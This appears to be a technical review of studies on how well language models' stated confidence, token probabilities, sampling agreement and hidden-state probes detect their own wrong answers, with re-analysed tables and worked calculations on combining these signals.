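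A linear probe on the hidden state at the first token after the answer separated wrong answers the model would later reject from those it would endorse, with an AUROC of 0.89. The paper also reports 0.96, probably from a probe trained on wrong answers alone. The best combination of stated confidence and token probability reached 0.72. The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects only part of the model's internal evaluation of its answer.

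The probe that scored 0.89 was trained to predict the model's own verdict, so the high score means that the hidden state already contains the verdict before anyone asks for one. The probe grouped the missed errors with the right answers because the model endorsed both. This is no evidence that the hidden state marks the missed errors as wrong.

The second answers give better evidence of unused information. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new ones were right. No combination of the model's outputs predicted which new answers were right (AUROC 0.475), while the probe reached 0.614. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.774 and the outputs 0.568. So the hidden state holds some information about the correct answer that the stated confidence lacks, though the signal is weak in Gemma.

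The researchers explain the results with a distinction between recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a name and still recognize that a suggested one is wrong. Similarly, a model can produce an answer by one process and judge it by another. They argue that token probability alone could never reveal an error, because the model always chooses the most probable answer. That is too strong, since the most probable of many answers may have a probability of only 0.2, which is a good reason for doubt. Their better evidence is that, among wrong answers, token probability did no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject (0.481), while stated confidence did much better (0.737).

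Another experiment tested whether the model uses the hidden state at the token after the answer. Scrambling the answer's tokens in the verification prompt almost abolished the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original state at that token, in layer 30, brought back 74% of the ability. Removing the state from an otherwise intact prompt had no effect, because the answer's last token held the same information. A probe could also predict the verdict from the hidden states at two later tokens, but restoring those states did nothing, so a probe can read information from a place where the model doesn't use it.

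### Standing by an answer

In a later study, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposed that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence with no mention of what would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it or withdraw it and reply "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the confidence score predicted each outcome and took the difference:

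$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{commit or abstain}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{right or wrong}}$$

Over 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the average difference was 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for the calibrated probability of the answer's token. In the four models that didn't write a reasoning trace, the token probability also predicted correctness better (0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence).

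A positive difference proves little by itself, because a perfectly honest confidence score can produce one. Suppose a model's confidence $c$ is calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model abstains whenever $c$ is below 0.5. The confidence then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. It can't predict correctness perfectly, because an answer at 0.7 is still wrong 30% of the time. Right answers have density $2c$, and the share of wrong answers below $c$ is $2c - c^2$, so

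$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{right or wrong}} = \int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

The difference is 0.17, about the same as the average that Kumaran found.

To address this problem, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence everything that a linear function of the token probability could predict, in the four models without traces. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at chance (0.49). When he did the reverse, the remainder of the token probability predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

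This result rules out stated confidence being just a noisy copy of the token probability, with noise that has no effect on the decision. It doesn't show whether the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain is a signal about commitment or noise that affects both the stated number and the decision, because either would produce this pattern. The distinction makes little difference to someone using the number, since in both cases part of it is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

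The result for reasoning models is less certain. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. But Kumaran notes that the probability of one answer token is a poor measure of uncertainty after a long reasoning trace. In four of seven combinations, stated confidence predicted correctness better than that probability did. Removing the token probability therefore removes less of the information available to the model.

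The audit of Qwen2.5 models also fits the commitment account poorly, because the models' stated confidence hardly predicted whether they would bet on an answer. But these models were small and may not have understood the scoring rule.

### Hidden states that add little about correctness

A model's stated confidence can fall short of its hidden states only if the hidden states contain more information about whether the answer is correct. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a case where the hidden states apparently contained no extra information. Gemma 3 27B answered 1,000 multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions. A probe on the last token before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the calibrated probability of the chosen option.

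The same hidden state predicted the model's confidence scores much better than it predicted correctness. It explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated token probability, and only part of this explained variance was common to both scores. Both scores may therefore draw on one internal state that contains more information about the model's confidence than either score does, but little about whether the answer is right.

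That state also strongly affected behavior. When the researchers let the model abstain and steered its hidden states, it abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed only from 59% to 54%.

The table compares the probes from the three Gemma studies that Kumaran led. The last column shows the best score from the model's outputs, such as stated confidence and token probability.

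| Study | What the probe predicted | Probe, AUROC | Outputs, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention, Gemma 3 27B | Whether the answer is right | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Commitment, Gemma 4 31B | Whether the answer is right | 0.66 | About 0.66 |
| Commitment, Gemma 4 31B | Whether the model will commit to it | 0.94 | About 0.82 |
| Error detection, Gemma 3 27B | Whether the model will endorse its answer | 0.99 | 0.91 |
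| Error detection, Gemma 3 27B | Whether a changed answer will be right | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The probes in these studies predict what the model will do next much better than they predict whether it is right. A probe that predicts behavior with an AUROC of 0.94 doesn't show that the model has hidden knowledge of its mistakes.

The low scores for correctness don't show that such knowledge is absent either. Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probes did much better, and they were trained on about 10,000 questions. The abstention study's probe was trained on about 800 at a time and read the hidden state at a token before the answer.

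The multiple-choice format may have mattered too. A model that narrows four options to two and then guesses will be right about half the time. Its hidden state can show that it is unsure between the two, but neither a probe nor the model's stated confidence can predict which guesses will be right. The format therefore limits the AUROC that any signal could reach.

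## Model size and post-training

Deployed models are often larger than those in most probing studies and have usually gone through more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Post-training includes instruction tuning and, for reasoning models, reinforcement learning that rewards answers that pass a program's check. Size and post-training don't affect all three signals in the same way, so a ranking of the signals in a small model may not hold for a large one.

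### Probes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

Of the nine models that Yuan and colleagues probed, six come from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Model | Maths problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated on 100 problems | AUROC on 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
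| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | Above 0.9 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | Not reported |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the cross-validated AUROC falls to 0.669 at 7B, then rises to 0.977 at 72B. Yuan and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models make fewer and less systematic errors, which are harder for a linear probe to separate from correct answers. The evidence for a dip is weak, because each probe was trained on only 100 problems and no model above 8B was scored on new problems. Of the three Qwen2.5 models that were, the 3B model stands out at 0.96, while the other two, including the 7B model, scored 0.72 and 0.74.

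In this family, the probe's score follows the model's accuracy more closely than its size. The 7B and 14B models solved the most problems and have the lowest cross-validated scores, while the 72B model solved the fewest and has the highest. Oddly, the 72B model solved about half as many problems as the 7B model. Many of its solutions may have stopped early or used a format the grader couldn't read. In that case, the probe may have been detecting unfinished solutions, which is much easier than detecting faulty reasoning. The study's text-only control wouldn't reveal this, because it covers only the first step of the 3B model's solutions.

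Hussain and Kantarcioglu's one-layer probe also did best on Qwen2.5-72B but did much worse on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe's performance therefore seems to depend on the model and the test at least as much as on size.

### Stated numbers and agreement in larger models

The evidence on model size is better for verbalized confidence. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. Each model wrote a short analysis, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. For the Qwen3 family, they also drew ten more samples per question and measured how many gave the same option. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned versions with reasoning mode off.

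| Model | Accuracy | Verbalized confidence, ECE | Verbalized confidence, AUROC | Sampling consistency, ECE | Sampling consistency, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.663 | 0.526 | 0.334 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 0.499 | 0.584 | 0.299 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 0.370 | 0.691 | 0.258 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 0.320 | 0.712 | 0.226 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 0.266 | 0.704 | 0.178 | 0.768 |
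| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 0.228 | 0.689 | 0.082 | 0.817 |

The ECE of verbalized confidence falls by two thirds from the smallest model to the largest, but nearly all of that drop comes from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. ECE and accuracy add up to 0.90 to 0.93 at every size, so the models probably stated about 90% confidence on average, whether they were right a quarter of the time or most of the time.

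The AUROC of verbalized confidence rose with model size up to about 4B parameters and then stayed near 0.70, while the AUROC of sampling consistency kept rising. On these questions, the gap between the two signals was widest in the largest model.

Tao and colleagues report that the correlation between calibration (ECE) and ranking (AUROC) was generally low across the 80 models. For example, Phi-4-reasoning had an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.578, while o1-mini had a worse ECE, 0.218, but a better AUROC, 0.776. Phi-4-reasoning got 92% of its scored answers right, so consistently high confidence was enough to give it a low ECE.

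The correlation was closest to zero for a third way of measuring confidence from the text, in which a separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, rated how certain each answer's wording sounded. This method had the best average ECE and AUROC of the single-answer methods, but its AUROC was higher for the 0.6B model (0.763) than for the 32B one (0.705). Tao and colleagues found that small models often didn't follow the requested format, and that the judge rated those answers, many of which were wrong, as uncertain. The judge also saw the question, so it may have given lower ratings to answers it could identify as false.

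### Before and after post-training

To isolate the effect of post-training, Tao and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six Qwen3 models. Each cell in the table gives the base model's score, then the post-trained model's. Token probability is averaged over the whole response.

| Model | Verbalized confidence, ECE | Verbalized confidence, AUROC | Token probability, ECE | Token probability, AUROC |
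|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.711 → 0.663 | 0.501 → 0.526 | 0.546 → 0.579 | 0.575 → 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 0.539 → 0.499 | 0.538 → 0.584 | 0.435 → 0.539 | 0.560 → 0.616 |
| 4B | 0.403 → 0.370 | 0.643 → 0.691 | 0.324 → 0.418 | 0.573 → 0.654 |
| 8B | 0.359 → 0.320 | 0.660 → 0.712 | 0.310 → 0.363 | 0.565 → 0.572 |
| 14B | 0.335 → 0.266 | 0.624 → 0.704 | 0.270 → 0.292 | 0.595 → 0.700 |
| 30B | 0.324 → 0.264 | 0.637 → 0.733 | 0.253 → 0.269 | 0.558 → 0.733 |

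Verbalized confidence improved on both measures in all six pairs, which fits Mahaut and colleagues' finding that it always did better on instruction-tuned models. Token probability's ranking improved in five of the six pairs, but its calibration got worse in all six, although the text of the study says it improved in the same way as verbalized confidence. At 4B, accuracy barely changed (52.6% and 52.9%), so the larger calibration error must come from a change in the probabilities. Post-training probably makes a model's wording more predictable, which raises the average token probability without making the answers more accurate.

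Post-training seems to affect probes less. In Orgad and colleagues' TriviaQA results, instruction tuning lowered the weakest-token baseline's score but hardly changed the probe's. For small post-trained models, probes can also predict mistakes much better than stated confidence does. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of TriviaQA answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Linear probes on its hidden states had AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token.

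### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared three models at successive stages of training. The first was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B. The second was a version that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning fine-tuned on long reasoning traces written by a stronger model. The third, Skywork-OR1, added reinforcement learning on maths to the distilled version. The table gives the scores for each model's verbalized confidence.

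| Questions | ECE, instruct | ECE, distilled | ECE, reinforcement learning | AUROC, instruct | AUROC, distilled | AUROC, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.928 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 | 0.603 | 0.798 | 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
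| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.556 | 0.777 | 0.876 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.615 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 | 0.732 | 0.769 | 0.789 |

The step from the distilled model to the final one is the clearest test of reinforcement learning. ECE fell in all 12 comparisons, which include a similar 14B series whose reinforcement learning used code, and AUROC rose in nine. Higher accuracy can't explain all of these improvements, because the 32B model's AUROC on AIME rose by 0.115 in this step even though its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 51.3%.

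Distillation made calibration worse on factual questions, and reinforcement learning only returned the 32B model to its original level. The comparison is uneven, though, because Zeng and colleagues scored only the questions a model attempted. Across the two factual sets, the instruction-tuned 32B model declined 2,492 questions, the distilled one 76 and the one trained with reinforcement learning 63, so the two later models had to state their confidence on many questions that the first had skipped. Declining is also a confidence signal, and reasoning training nearly eliminated it.

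*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated on factual questions too. It compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with their four instruction-tuned counterparts on six question sets. Each model stated its confidence by choosing one of ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better in 33 of 36 comparisons. GLM-Z1, for instance, got fewer NonambigQA questions right than GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

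The count of 33 is a little too high, because two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical scores on all six sets, presumably from a copying error. The format of the request also matters. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead of a range, three of four reasoning models had an ECE on NonambigQA at least as high as their counterparts'. All four still had a better AUROC, by 0.07 to 0.15. The effect of format probably explains part of the conflict with Zeng and colleagues, who also asked for numbers.

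The benefit seems to come from writing a long trace, not from the training alone. Yoon and colleagues gave ordinary instruction-tuned models three examples of long, exploratory reasoning, and GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796. In another test, they had GPT-4.1 cut the detours and second thoughts from the distilled model's traces before the model stated its confidence. The distilled model's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, and its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734.

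Removing only phrases such as "I think" raised the AUROC to 0.837. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the model using just two confidence levels, but merging levels normally loses ranking information. GPT-4.1, which rewrote the traces, may have added some of its own knowledge. In one published example, it changed "I don't recall any" to a statement that none exist.

Deleting the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence made little difference. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a more thorough self-assessment, in which the model rereads its whole trace in a second round and updates its confidence but not its answer.

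Tao and colleagues also found that reasoning mode improves verbalized confidence, and say that this doesn't require higher accuracy. But accuracy rose in all eight of their Qwen3 pairs, for example from 59% to 84% at 8B. They excluded responses with no readable answer, and reasoning models often reached the length limit before answering, so the reasoning models' scores probably leave out some of the hardest questions. AUROC still rose in seven of the eight pairs, which is better evidence of a real gain than the fall in ECE.

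Neither the Zeng nor the Yoon study tested probes. Yuan and colleagues present their DeepSeek-R1 7B result as evidence about reinforcement learning, but that model is distilled, which Zeng and colleagues class as supervised fine-tuning. Its probe score shows that mistakes remain detectable after training on another model's traces, but it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

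### Step-by-step prompts can hide mistakes

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested how asking for step-by-step reasoning changes error detection. On MMLU, the request raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 81% to 92%, but the AUROC of its answer-token probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.76. For a distilled reasoning model, accuracy rose from 55% to 77% and AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.64. The reasoning a model has already written makes its answer very probable, whether or not the answer is right.

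They then tested eight detection methods that need no training, using three such prompts, four models, four datasets and two ways of grading. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations. The table gives the number of falls for each method, out of 96 combinations. The number for verbalized confidence was calculated by subtracting the other methods' falls from 440.

| Method | Times AUROC fell |
|---|---|
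| In-context sharpness (token predictions inside the model) | 68 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a prompt (the model compares its answer with samples) | 68 |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 64 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment (agreement across samples) | 56 |
| Hidden score (untrained score from hidden states) | 53 |
| EigenScore (spread of hidden states across samples) | 48 |
| Verbalized confidence | 42 |
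| Attention score (untrained score from attention weights) | 41 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that consistency methods hold up better than methods based on internal states or self-evaluation. Their counts support this only in part. The two consistency methods, EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT with entailment, declined less often than the token-probability scores, but the attention score declined less often than either. Verbalized confidence, which they name as one of the methods hurt most, seems to be one of the least affected. A count of 48 means that a method got worse about half the time, and the counts don't show how large the changes were.

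Part of the decline may occur because the errors that step-by-step reasoning corrects are the slips that detectors find most easily. Repeated, confident errors would then make up a larger share of those that remain. The study deliberately left out trained probes, so it doesn't show whether their AUROC also falls.

Cheng and colleagues' results don't contradict Tao and colleagues' finding that token probabilities gave better rankings in reasoning mode, because Cheng and colleagues compared step-by-step answers with direct ones, while Tao and colleagues compared long traces with short analyses and averaged the probabilities over the whole response.

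### Open weights and closed models

A probe needs hidden states, which companies don't release for their closed models. The probe results above therefore come from open models, with the main exception of Anthropic's earlier work on P(IK). The base and post-trained pairs and Cheng and colleagues' results also come from open models.

Verbalized confidence can be measured from a model's reply alone, so there is much more evidence on closed models. Tao and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs of 0.748 for GPT-4.1, 0.755 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.790 for Grok 3, with ECEs of 0.176, 0.119 and 0.081 respectively. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than a random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

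Cacioli reports a worse result from earlier work, in which the stated confidence of seven frontier models failed a test of whether it was usable at all. The prompt in that work asked only for a percentage, while Tao and colleagues' prompt asked for an analysis first, which may explain some of the difference.

Sampling also works on closed models, but fewer studies have tried it. One is the small trivia test on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Another, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), included stated numerical confidence and a sampling-based score in a comparison that covered small GPT-5 models. Nobody outside the companies can check whether a probe would beat either signal in those closed models.

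## Combining the signals

A system that computes two confidence scores for the same answer can merge them by averaging or by training a small classifier on both. Published results range from a gain of 0.13 in AUROC to a loss of 0.15. The effect depends largely on whether the scores are wrong on different answers and on how good the better one already was.

### Averaging stated confidence with agreement

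Del and colleagues tested the simplest combination on three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their 17 question sets cover mathematics (three sets), science and related subjects, or STEM (eight), and humanities (six). Each model wrote ten traces per question, each with a stated confidence. To estimate AUROC for a smaller number of samples $K$, the researchers repeatedly drew $K$ traces from the ten. Their combined score is

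$$\text{combined} = \lambda \cdot \text{agreement} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 by default.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question twice and picks C both times, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%. Agreement is 1, $\bar{c}$ is 0.85, and the combined score is 0.925. If the second sample instead picks D at 60%, the two answers tie and the procedure chooses one at random. If it chooses C, agreement is 0.5, $\bar{c}$ is 0.90, and the combined score is 0.70. If it chooses D, the combined score is 0.55.

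With two samples, a disagreement lowers the score by 0.25, the same amount as a 50-point drop in stated confidence. Stated confidence rarely differs that much between questions, so nearly every question with matching answers ranks above every question with split ones, and stated confidence mostly sets the order within each group. This helps explain why Del and colleagues found that AUROC barely changed over a wide range of $\lambda$.

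The table gives AUROC averaged over the models and question sets.

| Score | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, two samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
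| Combined, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, using both signals with two samples works better than using either one with eight. This saves computation, since each extra sample requires another full reasoning trace. Compared with a single stated confidence, the two-sample combination gains 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in the other two groups. The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 12 points "on average", but that figure is for mathematics.

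AIME makes up a third of the mathematics average but has only 60 problems, and gpt-oss-20b solved about 96% of them, which leaves two or three mistakes to rank. Without AIME, the two-sample combination still scores higher than a single stated confidence (0.816 against 0.737), but its lead over the average of eight stated confidences shrinks from 0.028 to 0.004. The eight-sample combination keeps a lead of about 0.04.

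The starting point may also have been a little low, because the main prompt told the models to treat their answer as settled and report how certain they felt. In a separate comparison on mathematics, that prompt had an AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.732 for a plain request for a confidence number.

Combining the signals doesn't always help. On GPQA, using both signals from eight samples did slightly worse than using eight stated confidences alone for gpt-oss-20b (0.813 against 0.820) and for the DeepSeek model (0.833 against 0.836). Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from combining signals in their small trivia test.

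### What a second signal has to add

When two scores rank a right answer and a wrong one in opposite orders, their average follows the score with the larger margin. Averaging therefore raises AUROC when it corrects more pairs than it newly gets wrong. It can improve on both scores only if each correctly orders some pairs that the other gets wrong, and by a wide enough margin.

The table shows four answers with the same stated confidence in two cases. Agreement is over ten samples.

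| Answer | Outcome | Stated confidence | Agreement, case A | Average, case A | Agreement, case B | Average, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Right | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In case A, stated confidence wrongly puts answer 3 above answer 2, and agreement wrongly puts answer 4 above answer 1. Each error is 0.1, and the other signal orders the same pair correctly by at least 0.4, so the average orders every pair correctly. In case B, the model gives the wrong answer 3 in all ten samples. Stated confidence ranks answer 3 above answer 2, and agreement can't correct that error. Agreement also moves answer 3 above answer 1 in the average, although stated confidence had that pair in the right order,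 and the average's score falls to 0.50.

The same condition has a compact form if the scores follow normal distributions. Let $d$ be Cohen's $d$ for each signal, so that AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$ as before. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two signals among right answers, and suppose it is the same among wrong ones. After rescaling both signals to the same spread, their average has

$$d_{\text{avg}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}}$$

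Two signals that each have an AUROC of 0.75 reach 0.83 together if they are uncorrelated, 0.78 if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.76 if it is 0.9. If signal 1 is the stronger, the average beats it only when

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1} > \sqrt{2 + 2\rho} - 1$$

If the stronger signal has an AUROC of 0.80, averaging it with an uncorrelated second signal helps only if the second has an AUROC of at least 0.64. At a correlation of 0.5, the second signal needs at least 0.73. Below these levels, the average is worse than the stronger signal alone, which a classifier that learns the weights could avoid by giving the second signal less than half of the weight.

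This explains how Del and colleagues could gain so much from agreement between two samples, a poor signal by itself. Two samples either match or differ, so the AUROC of agreement depends only on how much more often right answers have matching samples than wrong answers do. On the larger of their two main mathematics sets, the AUROC was 0.661, which implies a difference of 32 percentage points. If, for example, the samples matched for 95% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, and each right answer were compared with each wrong one, agreement would rank 35% of these comparisons correctly, get 3% backwards and leave 62% tied.

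Stated confidence can break those ties. Its AUROC with two samples was 0.811, and if it ranks tied pairs as well as any others, the combination should reach about 0.35 + 0.62 × 0.811 = 0.85. Del and colleagues measured 0.855. The 95% is an assumption, but values from 90% to 98% give results between 0.84 and 0.86. If the two signals had been closely related, stated confidence would already have ordered most of the 35% correctly, and agreement would have added little.

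Del and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the two signals. It was low with few samples and rose as they added more, and it was lower in mathematics than in the other subjects. Combining helped most where the correlation was lowest.

A low correlation isn't enough, though, because two useless scores can also have a low correlation. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of a method for guaranteeing a limit on a model's error rate, tests learned combinations of scores in 34 settings. The correlations between the scores were 0.31 to 0.58, but combining them raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average. The gain was probably small because the scores were weak. On seven of the eight tasks, two of them had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.62.

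### Switching between signals

Agreement can't rank answers when all the samples match, so a detector can use agreement when the samples differ and another signal when they don't. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) built such a detector in *From Tokens to Semantics*. It uses semantic entropy when ten sampled responses fall into more than one group of meanings, and a classifier trained on token probabilities when they all fall into one group. A "stacked" alternative uses a single classifier, trained on both signals, for every question.

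One study tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, all the samples agreed on 39% to 99% of the questions with a false answer. Token probabilities caught some of these mistakes. But 21% to 56% of the mistakes with full agreement, again depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer, so both signals missed them.

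The stacked classifiers were best in nearly half of the comparisons. But on GPT-5.4, methods that need no graded answers led or tied on six of the seven datasets. On one set of financial summaries, the switching detector scored 0.409, worse than chance, while a version of semantic entropy that measures degrees of similarity scored 0.750. The rankings are uncertain because each dataset had only 30 to 200 examples, and the leading method's 95% interval always overlapped at least one competitor's.

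### Adding a probe to everything outside the model

Most probe studies compare a probe with one output score at a time. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses many kinds of evidence from the output. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, a recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and names its identifier in a public catalogue. The other consists of multiple-choice questions.

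Their baseline combines five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The identifiers in the response | The letter chosen |
| Form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | The full response | The text of the chosen option |
| Generation and sampling | Token probabilities, agreement across samples, explicit confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, agreement among six samples |
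| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | Question and all options |

They fit a logistic regression to each kind of evidence, then another to the five resulting scores. To test the hidden states, they add a sixth score from a linear probe 70% of the way through the network. The baseline and the fused detector use the same five output scores, so any difference between them comes from the probe. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the gain as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect AUROC.

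| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain | Share of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 | 24% |

The probe's AUROC was much higher on recall, but the probe added far less there because the baseline left almost no room for improvement. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier scored 0.983. Li and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it contained an identifier missing from the catalogue, so a real identifier for the wrong technique counted as correct. Models also repeat the same invented identifiers across prompts, and the main split separated prompts but not identifiers, so a classifier could memorize many of the fakes. Anyone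 with the catalogue could find all of them by looking them up.

A better probe made little difference. Li and colleagues turned each identifier into a statement that it exists and trained the probe on those statements. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding it to the baseline rose only from 0.002 to 0.004. When they instead held out a fifth of the identifiers at a time, which also changed the labels, the baseline scored 0.809, the probe 0.832 and the two together 0.838. That gain of 0.029 over the baseline matches Qwen's on multiple choice, so the small gain in the main test is probably due more to the task than to the probe.

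The multiple-choice gains depend on how much the baseline covers:

- Without the generation and sampling evidence, Qwen's baseline falls to 0.568, and the probe's gain jumps to 0.257. Yet the fused score of 0.825 is slightly below the 0.829 of the probe alone, so the four remaining kinds of evidence did a little harm.
- The generation and sampling evidence alone scores 0.826 for Qwen, better than the full baseline. Measured against that, the probe adds 0.023.
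- Llama writes an explanation with its answer. Including this text in the baseline reduces the probe's gain from 0.060 to 0.039.
- A nonlinear network in place of Qwen's linear probe adds only 0.005, with an interval that includes zero.

The multiple-choice baseline also leaves out stated confidence, so some of what the probe adds there might also be available by asking the model.

The same caution about baselines applies to vision-language models. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a classifier using position alone, meaning where a word falls in the output, detected false content with an AUROC of about 0.83. Adding several internal detectors raised this to 0.89. The gain looks larger in AUPRC, which rose from 0.51 to 0.71.

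Combining detectors that use the same source often helps little. Hussain and Kantarcioglu combined four detectors that all use hidden states. The combination was worse than the best single detector by 0.031 on TruthfulQA and 0.062 on RAGTruth, and they recommend using one probe. Output scores overlap in a similar way. In Wang's financial test, a reviewer who checks the 20% of Qwen's answers ranked most doubtful catches 37% of its mistakes if the ranking uses P(True), 38% if it uses the combined output scores and 45% if it uses the probe.

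### All three signals on the same answers

Li and colleagues' recall test combines the three signals, since its baseline includes agreement and stated confidence. But the test mixes them with a dozen other features, and the task was nearly solved without the probe, so the result shows little about how the three work together.

*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design. It has models grade students' answers and trains one calibrated score on verbalized confidence, consistency and a signal it calls latent confidence, along with the length of the student's answer and a measure of how ambiguous it is.

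No published study turned up that scores a probe, stated confidence and agreement separately, in pairs and all together on the same answers.

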